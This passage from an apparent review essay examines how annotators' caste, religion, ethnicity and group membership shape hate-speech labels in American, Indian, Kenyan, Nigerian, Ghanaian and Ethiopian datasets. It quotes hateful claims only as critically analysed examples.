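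Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs against Black people, gay people and women. They recruited annotators through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and for each slur, six to nine people from the group it targets labeled 100 texts. Annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each text as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't.

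For the slurs against Black and gay people, the annotators generally wanted fewer texts reported when they imagined an author from the targeted group. An outsider who labels such a post harmful may therefore understand the word but have imagined a different author. Annotators usually see a post without the writer's name, picture or friends, so they have to imagine who wrote it. Perspective API, a widely used automated toxicity detector, scores texts containing the n-word as if the author were an outsider. The average gap between its score and the share of annotators who wanted a text reported was 0.14 for an imagined outsider and 0.42 for an imagined insider.

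Members of the same group also disagreed, and alpha was no higher than 0.33 on any question. Some knew things that others didn't. One annotator read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, who made the album *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community isn't enough to make someone's labels a reliable standard.

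That conclusion seems right, but one of the lowest figures may be misleading. Alpha was −0.06 for whether to report texts in which an outsider uses the n-word. Alpha can be near zero when people disagree, but also when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because chance alone would then produce high agreement. Two annotators who each reported 95% of texts at random would match about 90% of the time and still have an alpha of about 0. Few people accept this word from outsiders, so the annotators may have largely agreed.

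Black and white annotators don't always rate dialect and reclaimed words differently. Sap and colleagues also included posts in African American English, a family of dialects that automated systems often mistake for toxic language. They expected white annotators to find these posts more offensive than Black annotators did, but detected no difference in either study. Politics predicted the ratings better than race did. Conservative annotators were more likely to rate the posts as racist, especially those containing a reclaimed form of the n-word.

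### Harmful to whom

How well outsiders judge harm also depends on whose harm the researchers ask about. Suppose a Muslim annotator and Marina, the Coptic applicant, both read a joke about Copts. If the question is "Is this harmful to you?", he can truthfully say no. If it is "Is this harmful to Copts?", he has to predict the reaction of people he may hardly know, and Marina has to speak for several million others. If it is "Is this harmful to anyone?", each of them only has to think of one person the joke would hurt. He could answer no to the first question and yes to the other two without changing his mind about the joke.

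Results in this field are hard to compare because researchers asked annotators different questions. Suvarna and colleagues asked how harmful a comment was to a named target group. Goyal and colleagues asked whether a comment was rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Sap and colleagues asked how offensive and how racist annotators themselves found a post, while Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave a definition of hate speech that depends on intent to attack a group's dignity. An annotator could reasonably call a clumsy question about headscarves harmful to Muslims while also saying that its author intended no attack.

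Wang and colleagues asked the same people about harm to themselves and harm to others. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
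| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |

The gap between groups depends on whether annotators rate harm to themselves or harm to others. Black and white annotators differed by 0.39 points on harm to themselves but by only 0.19 on harm to others. The gap between women and men shrank from 0.21 to 0.08. A researcher who asked only about harm to others would therefore conclude that an annotator's background matters half as much, or less.

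Annotators also seem to have agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves. Wang and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.658 for others and 0.568 for self, where higher means more agreement, although they write that people were more consistent about harm to themselves.

These group differences don't seem to come from images of the annotators' own group. Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images and compared women with men again. The contrast between the two groups' self-other differences fell only from 0.155 to 0.140. Removing 200 images related to race or nationality made just as little difference to the contrast between white and non-white annotators. If minority annotators were mainly reacting to attacks on themselves, the contrasts should have shrunk more. Minority annotators may instead be stricter about images in general, which fits the weak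 in-group effect that Giorgi and colleagues found.

The tendency to rate harm to others more highly may also explain some of the amplified harm in *ModelCitizens*. A gay annotator judging how harmful a comment is to the LGBTQ community can consult their own reaction, while a straight annotator can only think about other people. Out-group ratings could then be higher even if both annotators knew the same things and neither was prejudiced. This can't be the whole explanation, because the question had the same form for posts about Asians, where outsiders more often missed harm.

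Wang and colleagues recommend asking about harm to self and harm to others separately. They also point out that annotators rarely learn who the "others" are, so one person may picture the general public while another pictures their own children. Naming the group, as Suvarna and colleagues did, solves that problem. Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking members of the target group how harmful a post is to them personally and asking outsiders to predict those answers. They could then distinguish outsiders who can't predict the group's reaction from those who predict it correctly and still think the post is acceptable.

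### American annotators and American groups

Suvarna, Goyal, Sap, Mostafazadeh Davani and their colleagues recruited only in the United States, and everyone in the image study by Wang and colleagues lived there or in Britain. Most of the evidence concerns race, gender and sexuality. The dataset that Giorgi and colleagues used also covers religion, disability and national origin, but its racial categories, such as Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander, would be of little use in Cairo or Nairobi.

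The finding that outsiders so often amplify harm is the least likely to apply elsewhere. If Americans do this partly because they are afraid of seeming racist, the tendency depends on many people disapproving of open racism. Where politicians and newspapers routinely insult a minority, majority annotators have less reason to be cautious and may never have heard anyone object to the insults, so they could miss harm much more often. Sap and colleagues limited their study to Americans because views on race and politics vary so much between countries, and they suggested caste in India for future research.

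## Caste and religion in Indian harm labels

Several Indian datasets label caste abuse and attacks on religious minorities, but few record their annotators' caste, which researchers would need to compare how people of different castes label the same post.

India has thousands of castes, which are groups that people are born into and mostly marry within. Hindus traditionally ranked these groups and tied many of them to a particular kind of work. Many people from the Scheduled Castes call themselves Dalits, and many from the Scheduled Tribes call themselves Adivasis, which means "original inhabitants". Indian Muslims and Christians have castes too, so a person can face hostility for both caste and religion.

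A developer who knows only that an annotator is Indian can't tell whether a caste insult targets people like the annotator or is one their relatives use. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 20,000 random tweets from India, all posted within 24 hours in September 2022, using detailed fixed rules. They found that 1.7% were hateful, compared with 0.2% in Kenya and 0.3% in Nigeria. Of the hateful tweets from India, 41% attacked a religion, mostly Islam. The annotators were two men and a woman, all Indian citizens under 30 with an undergraduate education. The paper doesn't report their religion or caste. Muslims are about 14% of India's population, so three Indians picked at random would include no Muslims 64% of the time and a Muslim majority only 5% of the time.

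Among the twelve countries and languages in the study, caste hatred appeared only in India, and it was rare even there. It may look rarer than it is, partly because annotators missed it. If none of the three annotators recognized a remark about someone's food or surname as a caste insult, the tweet would count as neutral.

### Activists who label abuse

Uli is a browser tool that hides abusive tweets from their recipients. To train it, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues recruited annotators for their experience of abuse (*The Uli Dataset*, 2023). Most were activists or researchers on gender and sexuality in India, and they identified as women or as LGBTQIA+. About twenty signed up and sixteen finished, six for Hindi and five each for Tamil and Indian English. At least a third identified as Muslim or Dalit. Most came from large cities such as Delhi and Chennai, one was from Sri Lanka, and some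 lived abroad or moved there during the project. All but one, who asked to stay anonymous, are co-authors of the paper.

The team had first interviewed more than thirty activists and researchers, who didn't mind if the tool hid too much. That makes sense for a tool that people switch on for themselves, because a mistake only hides one tweet from one reader. If a platform used the same labels to delete posts, a mistake would silence the writer.

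Annotators couldn't see who had received a tweet. In practice rounds, they disagreed partly because each imagined a different situation, so the team split its main question in two. Annotators said whether a post was gendered abuse when not directed at a person of marginalized gender or sexuality, and whether it was when directed at such a person. They also marked whether the post was explicit or aggressive. On 6,058 of about 23,000 posts, or roughly a quarter, at least one annotator gave different answers to the first two questions, so the imagined target affected the label.

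The next table gives agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on the posts that several people labeled.

| Question | Indian English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered abuse when not directed at a marginalized person? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Gendered abuse when directed at a marginalized person? | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Explicit or aggressive? | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

In all three languages, annotators agreed least about abuse directed at a marginalized person, the question closest to their own experience. They had practiced in pairs and discussed their differences, but they agreed no better than the online workers who judged memes for *Multi3Hate* (0.39 to 0.47 within each country). The comparison is rough because Arora and colleagues deliberately chose difficult posts. Existing abuse detectors had given half of the English and Hindi posts scores between 0.31 and 0.70, meaning the detectors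 gave inconclusive or conflicting results.

Some of the disagreement looks like confusion about the questions. A post that is abusive when directed at someone else should nearly always be abusive when directed at a trans woman too. (An exception would be taunting a man by calling him a woman.) Yet annotators answered 1,035 times that a post was abusive when directed at someone else but not when directed at a trans woman. That is about 15% of all the times their two answers differed, and two annotators account for more than 60% of the 1,035. The paper prints each question's explanation under the other question. If the annotators' guidelines had the same error, some annotators may have followed it.

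The rest is probably real disagreement. People who share a gender or sexuality can still differ in caste, religion and politics, or in how much abuse they have learned to ignore. Readers can't tell which of these differences mattered, because the paper doesn't break down the labels by caste or religion and the released data don't include the annotators' names. The Tamil annotators agreed with each other most, even though they were the most international of the three groups. That is slight evidence against the worry that including emigrants lowers agreement, but the team also selected the Tamil posts differently.

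Annotators who have experienced abuse therefore can't reliably substitute for one another. This matters for Uli because about four-fifths of its posts have only one annotator. If a third of the annotators were Muslim or Dalit and everyone labeled the same number of posts, two-thirds of those posts would have been labeled only by someone who was neither.

### A pilot for polling the public

The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, has tried a very different way of choosing annotators. In *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) propose that all social media platforms in a region train on one shared dataset, in which a representative sample of the public would label every post. They tested the idea on political hate speech in India, using tweets from the 2019 national election and memes from the 2024 one.

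Annotators chose among four actions: remove the post, downrank it (show it to fewer people), leave it alone, or uprank it (show it to more people). Chakraborti and colleagues prefer actions to definitions of hate speech because choosing an action forces annotators to weigh harm against free speech. But this also makes the labels harder to interpret as judgments of harm. Two people can find a caste insult equally vicious, yet one may choose "remove" while the other, who distrusts censorship, chooses "leave".

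The report lists every annotator's caste category and religion, which few reports do. The table compares the three pools with India. The caste figures for India are the Pew figures from the comparison with Indian Americans.

| | India | Labeling tweets (17 people) | Comparing tweets (25 people) | Labeling memes (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General category | 30% | 76% | 64% | 70% |
| Other Backward Classes | 35% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
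| Scheduled Castes and Tribes | 34% | 18% | 24% | 20% |
| Muslim | 14% | 12% | 16% | 15% |
| From West Bengal | about 8% | 59% | 52% | 55% |

The pools resembled India in religion but not in caste. Fewer than 1% of random samples of 17 Indians would contain at most one person from the Other Backward Classes. All the annotators from those classes were Muslim, so no pool included a Hindu from India's largest caste category. No pool included anyone from a Scheduled Tribe either. Every annotator had a degree or was studying for one. More than half came from West Bengal, where most people speak Bengali, although the tweets were mainly in English and Hindi.

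Even these unusually detailed records can't identify every Dalit, because Indian law allows only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists to belong to a Scheduled Caste. A Dalit family that converted to Islam or Christianity appears in a different category. Detailed records can also compromise annotators' privacy. The tables list each person's age, sex, job, caste, religion and state side by side, and a colleague could probably recognize several of them.

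Chakraborti and colleagues describe the study as a pilot with few annotators, meant to test the software and methods. It would be unfair to fault their proposal for the pilot's annotator pool, but the labels can't show what the Indian public thinks.

The annotators disagreed a great deal. For the 2024 report, the researchers added 333 tweets to an earlier collection. Each new tweet had 11 to 17 annotators, and a majority reported 15 of the tweets as impossible to classify. Of the other 318, the annotators were unanimous on 39 and disagreed "by a degree of 3" on 109, about a third. The report doesn't define this phrase, but with four ordered labels it almost certainly means that at least one person wanted the tweet removed and at least one wanted it promoted. Annotators disagreed to this degree on 60% of memes and were unanimous on only 8%.

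These figures exaggerate the disagreement, since one unusual answer is enough to put an item in the most divided group. If people pressed the wrong button 3% of the time, 46% of memes with 20 annotators would have at least one mistaken label. It would be more useful to know how the votes split, especially whether they split by caste or religion. The researchers had the data to check this but report no such comparison.

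Comparing the annotators' labels would have revealed little about caste, because only three of the 17 people who labeled tweets were from a Scheduled Caste. If Indians differ in strictness as much as D3's annotators do within a cultural zone, comparing those three with the 13 from the General category would reliably detect only a gap of more than 1.1 points on D3's scale from 0 to 4. The gap between the strictest and most lenient zones in D3 is less than half that size.

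Chakraborti and colleagues also needed to decide how far to downrank a post, so they had 25 people look at pairs of tweets and pick the more hateful one. They turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each tweet a strength:

probability of picking A over B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If tweet A has a strength of 3 and tweet B a strength of 1, people should pick A 75% of the time. Fitting the model finds the strengths that make everyone's actual choices most probable.

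Each person judged 290 pairs. Of these, 45 were all the possible pairs of ten tweets, and the scores for those ten matched the earlier labels fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match). The other 245 pairs came from the remaining tweets, most of which appeared in only one or a few pairs. Across all 290 pairs, the scores were almost unrelated to the labels (a correlation of 0.02). A second version of the model raised the correlation to 0.92, but that version started from the earlier labels, so most of the match is circular, as the researchers acknowledge.

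The model assumes that everyone shares a single scale of hatefulness, a limitation that more data wouldn't fix. Suppose all six Scheduled Caste annotators found tweet A more hateful than tweet B, and the other 19 annotators all found B more hateful. The model would estimate that people pick A 24% of the time and would rank B as worse. It would do the same if there were no group differences and each of the 25 people picked A about a quarter of the time.

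Chakraborti and colleagues' proposal to moderate more leniently when annotators disagree could also hurt minorities. The leniency is meant to preserve political debate, which is reasonable for an argument about taxes. But if mostly Dalits recognize a post as a caste insult, annotators will disagree about it, and the rule makes that disagreement a reason to leave the post up.

### Caste and class in one category

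Even when annotators notice caste abuse, the dataset may have no separate label for it. Kumar, Nandi and colleagues (2021), in *The ComMA Dataset V0.2*, collected about 15,000 social media comments in Meitei (the main language of the state of Manipur), Bangla, Hindi and English, and labeled them for aggression and several kinds of bias. They added a category for caste partway through, after reading Bangla comments about Ranu Mondol, who had begged at a railway station before becoming famous as a singer. One commenter wrote that Mondol and her daughter belonged back at the station with begging bowls. Another compared her to a dog that has tasted ghee (clarified butter).

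The category covers both caste and class. Kumar and colleagues combined them because it was often hard to tell whether a comment attacked Mondol's caste or her poverty, and because they wanted to keep the list of labels short. They add that the comments might have been much the same if she had been only poor or only from a low caste.

Both reasons are understandable, but the merged label prevents anyone from counting the caste insults in the dataset or checking whether a classifier trained on it detects caste abuse or mostly contempt for beggars. A platform may also need to separate caste abuse from insults to the poor, because Indian law punishes publicly humiliating someone for belonging to a Scheduled Caste and has no equivalent for insulting the poor.

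A comment that seems vague to one annotator may be clear to another. One commenter complained that Mondol "never ate on the floor" and sat at a dining table instead. Some readers take this as a joke about a poor woman's new manners, but someone whose family has had to eat apart from higher castes could easily see it as a remark about caste. The researchers could have kept "caste", "class" and "unclear" as separate labels and then checked which annotators chose each one.

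One of the paper's examples shows how much an annotator has to know. A Hindi comment says that nearly all the top government ministers are "15 percent" people. The paper's English translation describes them as beneficiaries of a 15% quota, the share of government jobs reserved for Scheduled Castes. But the Hindi doesn't mention quotas, and another comment in the dataset says that the General category is less than 15% of the population. The commenter may well have been complaining that upper castes run the government. The label is the same whether the comment attacks Dalits or upper castes, because it doesn't record which caste a comment is about.

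Adivasis are even harder to find in the data. Kumar and colleagues put tribal identity in a category for ethnic and racial bias, along with nationality, skin color and place of origin. An insult against a tribal community therefore gets the same label as one against Chinese people.

Annotators didn't agree well on the merged category, either. In a test on 208 Bangla comments, alpha was 0.49 for caste and class and between 0.66 and 0.81 for the other categories. The Hindi and Meitei test sets contained no caste comments. Seven of the eight annotators were Hindu and one was Muslim. The paper lists the towns they worked from, their degrees, their languages and, for most of them, their political leanings, but not their castes.

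### Attacks on Muslims that look like warnings

Annotators' beliefs, as well as their knowledge, can affect how they label religious abuse in India. India Hate Lab's *Hate Speech Events in India* (2025) counts 1,318 rallies, processions and other gatherings in 2025 where speakers attacked religious minorities. Muslims were a target at 98% of them and Christians at 12%. The organization looks for such events by following Hindu far-right groups, so its figures don't show how often people attack Hindus. But annotators of Indian posts are likely to encounter the kind of speech it recorded, because videos of nearly all the events first appeared on social media.

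Half of the speeches mentioned a conspiracy theory. "Love jihad" is the false claim that Muslim men trick Hindu women into marriage to convert them, and "thook jihad" is the false claim that Muslims spit in food meant for Hindus. An annotator who has never heard of thook jihad may be puzzled by a post about a restaurant. Explaining the term would solve that, but it wouldn't help with an annotator who believes the claim and sees the post as a public health warning. When such beliefs are common in the majority, adding more annotators from that group won't correct the label.

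*Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021) studied messages that spread fear of Muslims in Indian WhatsApp groups. Two PhD students labeled 500 posts, resolved their disagreements and used the results to train seven computer science undergraduates, who followed a flowchart. By the second round, most of the undergraduates labeled at least 70% of the fear-speech posts correctly, meaning as the PhD students had, and the researchers then explained the remaining mistakes to them. Training like this can teach people to recognize a disguised attack, but the undergraduates would also have learned to miss any kind of attack that the PhD students had missed.

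Another approach is to ask annotators what other people believe. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022) had six annotators from different Indian regions say whether a stereotype was "widely held by the society". Someone can answer yes without believing the stereotype or belonging to the group, so caste and religion should matter less here than for a question about offense, though they could still affect which stereotypes a person has heard. *IndiBias* (2024) scored each stereotype by how many of three annotators, two Hindu and one Muslim, recognized it. A stereotype that only the Muslim annotator had come across would score one out of three, the same as one that a single annotator marked by mistake.

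For *Indian-BhED* (2023), researchers who had read the literature on caste wrote sentences expressing stereotypes about caste and religion, then asked professors of linguistics, caste studies and Islamic studies to check them. The professors had 11 of the original 112 caste sentences removed as inaccurate or problematic, which suggests that specialist knowledge catches mistakes that general familiarity doesn't. A professor of caste studies can say whether a stereotype exists, but may be no better than anyone else at judging how much it hurts.

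### Who records caste

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report no annotator demographics. The rest most often report age, gender or language.

Recent Indian projects tend to describe their annotators by language and region. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI models' safety in several countries, had 12 Indian annotators, four each for Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Three people rated each answer, judging whether it encouraged harm "within the legal and social context" of India. *IndicGuard* (2026), a dataset and safety filter for Indian languages, covers caste discrimination and religious abuse, and reports using annotators from various regions and language groups. Annotators must read Tamil to label a Tamil post, but selecting them by language doesn't distinguish a Tamil Brahmin from a Tamil Dalit, and that difference matters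 when the post is about caste.

*IndicSafe* (2026) used employees of the organization that ran the study as annotators and collected no personal data about them. One of its prompts asks a model to explain why only one caste is truly intelligent. One model's answers to this prompt were among the five sets with the most divided judgments in the study. The model answered in several languages, and its answers may have varied, so the divided judgments don't prove that annotators disagreed about caste. Without personal data, nobody can check whether the annotators' backgrounds affected their judgments.

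References to caste can also be hard to label when they express pride. Four people labeled Punjabi song lyrics for *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), which warns that annotators may need context to tell discrimination from a reference to cultural or social identity. Many Punjabi songs celebrate the Jatts, a landowning caste. A Jatt listener may hear this as harmless boasting, while a Dalit from the same village whose family worked on Jatt land may hear a reminder of the Jatts' power.

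Some researchers have started to report their own caste. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), a study of caste and religion in GPT-4 Turbo's output, states that all six of its authors belong to the General category. It adds that their lack of experience as members of minority castes may have influenced their analysis. Readers can take that influence into account, which they can't do with the ComMA annotators, though disclosing it doesn't correct it.

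### Do dominant-caste annotators underrate caste harm?

The usual argument is that higher-caste annotators overlook caste harms because people rarely notice a system that works in their favor. *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (2024) makes a similar argument about researchers. The study found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, showed people from higher castes without any visible caste but drew people from oppressed castes as harmful stereotypes. The authors argue that researchers in India and the diaspora might not see this as a problem, since higher castes have had far better access to universities. If they are right about researchers, the same probably applies to annotators, who are often students and graduates from the same universities.

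No known study has measured whether dominant-caste annotators underrate caste harm, or by how much, so the claim that they do rests on argument. A direct test would compare how Dalit and dominant-caste annotators label the same posts, but none of the Indian projects described here reports doing this. Nor does any report a similar comparison for Adivasi annotators, or for Muslim and Christian annotators compared with Hindus.

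Indirect evidence makes it plausible that caste prejudice affects harm labels. American annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, and prejudice against Dalits is well documented. *FairI Tales* (2025) found that language models, which learn such associations from text that people wrote, were consistently biased against Dalits and tribal groups and in favor of Brahmins, the priestly caste at the top of the traditional order. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) collected Indian stereotypes and scored how offensive they were. The average score was 2.33 for stereotypes about Dalits and −0.74 for those about Brahmins. An annotator who grew up hearing such stereotypes about Dalits may find them ordinary.

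But the American evidence also includes many cases where outsiders saw more harm than the target group did. For posts about Muslims, Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders overstated harm roughly as often as they missed it. An upper-caste graduate in Delhi who knows that caste insults are illegal, and doesn't want to look like a bigot, might label any mention of a Dalit caste name as harmful, even when a Dalit writer uses it with pride. Dominant-caste annotators could therefore miss coded insults and overreact to explicit caste names. These mistakes would partly cancel out in an average, so a study would have to include both kinds of post and report them separately.

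Such a study would be easier to run in India than in the diaspora, where Dalits are scarce. It would need about as many people as the comparison of emigrants and residents, or about 170 in each group. Scheduled Castes make up roughly a quarter of India's population, so a large survey would reach enough of them, though researchers who recruit through universities or English-language platforms would find fewer. The two groups would also need similar levels of education, or the study might mistake an effect of education for an effect of caste.

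Some Dalits hide their caste, both in India and in the diaspora. Those willing to state it on a form may be more politically active than the rest and quicker to call a post harmful, so researchers who compared only them with dominant-caste annotators would probably overestimate how differently Dalits and dominant-caste people judge harm.

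## Ethnic power and region in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana

In Kenya, two annotators working on the same dataset disagreed about whether the ethnic groups that people attacked most often were minorities. None of the Indian projects had to settle a similar question about whether Dalits are a disadvantaged group.

Those two annotators were fact-checkers. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) report in *AfriHate* that Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk have no annotators available for African languages, so researchers usually recruit through local partners such as fact-checking groups and universities. These partners influence who becomes an annotator and sometimes which harms end up in the data.

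### Are the Kikuyu a minority?

*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) presents XtremeSpeech, a dataset of 20,297 social media passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. The researchers wanted affected communities, rather than companies or governments, to define harmful speech. To reach those communities, they chose 13 fact-checkers. Anthropologists on the team interviewed the candidates, who had to be local and independent of social media companies and large media corporations. The fact-checkers helped design the labels and collected the passages from Facebook, WhatsApp and other platforms, earning 1.50 euros for each one they submitted.

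The fact-checkers collected no neutral text, so every passage has one of three labels. Derogatory speech is uncivil but usually doesn't need removing. Exclusionary speech calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group, and dangerous speech has a reasonable chance of triggering harm. Platforms should generally remove both. The fact-checkers also recorded the target of each passage. To protect political debate, attacks on politicians, the media or the state could only be labeled derogatory.

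Two male fact-checkers labeled the 5,181 Kenyan passages. When the researchers discussed inconsistent labels with them, they found that the two men had classified the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin differently. At the time, Kenya's president was Uhuru Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, and his deputy was William Ruto, a Kalenjin who succeeded him in 2022. One fact-checker had labeled both groups ethnic minorities because the rest of the country opposes them on many issues. The other had labeled them indigenous groups because he thought they were too numerous and too well represented in power to be minorities.

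Each of them had a point. The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group, with about 17% of the population, and the Kalenjin are third, with about 13%. No group comes near a majority, so every Kenyan belongs to a minority by numbers alone. The Kikuyu and Kalenjin clearly weren't minorities in political power, but a group that governs the country can still be outnumbered and in danger in a particular town. After the disputed election of December 2007, mobs in the Rift Valley killed Kikuyu and drove others from their homes while a Kikuyu, Mwai Kibaki, was president.

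After several discussions, everyone agreed on a new target label, "large ethnic groups". The fact-checkers then rechecked every passage labeled as targeting an ethnic minority or an indigenous group, including those they had agreed on.

They also had to reconsider how extreme these passages were, because the definitions depend on who is targeted. A passage counts as dangerous only if it meets five conditions, including that the target group is historically disadvantaged and vulnerable to harm. An annotator who sees the Kikuyu as a ruling group therefore has reason to label a threat against them less severely, and a platform that followed that label would leave the threat up. The fact-checkers don't seem to have applied this condition strictly, since "Kikuyus", "killed" and "Rift" are among the most frequent words in the Kenyan passages labeled dangerous.

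The new label covers 2,273 Kenyan passages, compared with 77 for ethnic minorities and 195 for indigenous groups. Without it, a reader would probably have concluded that Kenyans mostly attack small or indigenous peoples.

The label's name is still misleading, because it refers to size while the researchers explain it in terms of power. Neither the Luhya, Kenya's second-largest group, nor the Luo have ever held the presidency. Maronikolakis and colleagues cite an incendiary post that associates "horrible things" with Luo Nyanza, the Luo home region, and it's unclear whether the post targets a minority or a large ethnic group. Any label that depends on who governs would also need review when power changes hands, as it did in 2024 when Kenya's parliament removed Ruto's Kikuyu deputy from office.

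The paper reports the fact-checkers' gender but not their ethnicity, so readers can't tell whether the man who saw the Kikuyu and Kalenjin as beleaguered belonged to either group.

### How often the fact-checkers agreed

To measure agreement, the researchers showed some of each fact-checker's passages, without the labels, to a second fact-checker from the same country. Krippendorff's alpha for the three labels was 0.24. The second fact-checker chose the same label for 78% of derogatory passages, 40% of exclusionary ones and 19% of dangerous ones.

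The 19% combines countries with very different rates. The Kenyans agreed on 57% of dangerous passages, compared with less than 6% in Brazil and India and zero in Germany, where the whole dataset had only 16 such passages. Perhaps Kenya's history of election violence gives people a shared idea of what a real threat sounds like. But the Kenyans agreed on just 12% of exclusionary passages, and when one thought a passage should be removed, the other agreed only 43% of the time.

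They also agreed with each other less about targets than any other team did (a kappa of 0.50, against 0.62 to 0.81). This fits the dispute over the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, though the paper doesn't state whether the researchers measured agreement before or after the relabeling.

The two fact-checkers chose the passages as well as labeling them, so an insult that neither man recognized never entered the data, and none of these figures measure such omissions. In most harm datasets, an insult that an annotator misses stays in the data with a "harmless" label that someone else can challenge.

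The share of women among the recorded targets probably depends more on the platforms the fact-checkers searched and the politics of each country than on the fact-checkers' gender. Women make up 8% of the recorded targets in Kenya, where both fact-checkers were men, and 42% in Brazil, where two of the three were women, but 7% in Germany, where all four were women.

### Ethnic or political

To apply the rule that attacks on the state are at most derogatory, annotators must separate political attacks from ethnic ones. In several African countries they often can't, because parties and ethnic groups overlap.

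Muhammad and colleagues collected tweets in 15 African languages and had native speakers label each one as hate, abuse or neutral, then choose the target of any hate. One tweet in Twi, a widely spoken language in Ghana, calls "the Ewe people who are members of NDC" animals. The NDC, one of Ghana's two main parties, has its stronghold in the Volta Region, where most Ewe live. The published label gives the target as "politics". An annotator could reasonably read the tweet that way, but an Ewe reader might well object that it names her people as well as the party.

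Three people labeled the Twi tweets, and an Ewe reader was unlikely to be among them because native speakers of Twi mostly belong to the Akan, Ghana's largest ethnic group. People often insult a group in a language that isn't the group's own. When they do, choosing annotators by native language favors people who share the writer's background over people who share the target's. Muhammad and colleagues state that their annotators came from different sociocultural backgrounds but give no breakdown by ethnicity. The Twi annotators didn't overlook ethnicity in general, since they marked it as a target in 245 tweets and politics in only 32.

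The same difficulty appears in Ethiopia. For *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), Ayele, Jalew and colleagues had five native speakers of Amharic label each of about 8,300 tweets, which they began collecting in January 2022, during the war in Tigray. One tweet denounces "the terrorist Oromo-led government"; the Oromo are Ethiopia's largest ethnic group. All five annotators called the tweet hate, but three gave the target as ethnicity, one as politics and one as both. Ayele, Jalew and colleagues note that most Ethiopian parties are ethnically based, and ethnicity and politics made up 83% of the main combinations of targets. Under the XtremeSpeech rules, the choice of target could decide whether the tweet stayed up.

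Ayele and colleagues describe their 11 annotators as ethnically and religiously diverse but don't list their ethnic groups. All had a master's degree or were studying for one. It would be useful to know whether any were Tigrayan, since people who wanted a national audience for attacks on Tigrayans had good reason to use Amharic.

In the Kinyarwanda part of *AfriHate*, the three annotators chose politics as a target 1,096 times and ethnicity 94 times. Rwanda's government has discouraged people from using ethnic labels in public since the 1994 genocide, so the annotators or the people who wrote the tweets may have been cautious. The tweets may also have been political, because native speakers took many of them from the accounts of public figures.

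Muhammad and colleagues released each annotator's individual labels, which most researchers don't do, but identified the annotators only by anonymous ID numbers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used this data to measure how often each pair of annotators agreed, and grouped those who agreed most. This can reveal factions within a pool, but not whether a faction's members share an ethnic group, a political outlook or just a low tolerance for swearing.

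### The Fulani and the four-person pool

Nigerians speak more than 522 languages, according to *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024), which covers the three most dominant: Hausa in the north, Yoruba in the west and Igbo in the east. A word's meaning can also vary by region. *Aboki* means "friend" in the north, but Muhammad and colleagues found that it can be an insult in the south. A Hausa speaker from Kano could easily miss the insult, and someone who grew up in Lagos might mistake a friendly greeting for one.

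*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) is unusual in recording its annotators' ethnicity. One was Hausa, one Yoruba, one Igbo and one Fulani, and two of the four were women. The later *HATEDAY* project, also by Tonneau and colleagues, gives only citizenship and gender for its three Nigerian and three Kenyan annotators, two women and one man from each country.

Three of the four *NaijaHate* annotators labeled each of roughly 36,000 tweets, following detailed fixed rules. All three agreed on 90% of tweets, and alpha was 0.7, far higher than for XtremeSpeech. But most of the tweets were easy to label, because about five-sixths came from a random sample in which fewer than 2% were hateful or offensive. The XtremeSpeech fact-checkers had only extreme passages to sort.

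If the four took equal turns, the Fulani annotator missed a quarter of the tweets attacking Fulani people, and the other two annotators on each remaining tweet could outvote them. The pool also had no one from the groups Nigerians usually mean by "minorities", such as the Tiv and the Ijaw. Tiv farmers and Fulani herders have fought over land for years, so a Tiv annotator might judge a post about herdsmen differently from all four.

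A separate dataset, *HERDPhobia* (Aliyu, Wajiga and colleagues, 2022), contains 6,174 Nigerian tweets with words such as "Fulani", "herdsmen" and "cow". Three annotators labeled 18% of them as hate against Fulani people, with moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57). For one short tweet in Nigerian Pidgin about "fulani malu" (*malu* means cow), one annotator chose hate, another not hate and the third indeterminate.

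The researchers, most of them at universities in northern Nigeria, don't report where the annotators came from or whether any were Fulani. The annotators' backgrounds matter because the guidelines treated factual statements as harmless, so the label on an accusation against herders could depend on whether the annotator believed it, as with "thook jihad" in India. Aliyu and colleagues found more hateful tweets in southern states, with the most in Lagos. That may reflect hostility in the south, but Lagos also has many Twitter users, and the paper doesn't adjust its counts for how much people in each state tweet.

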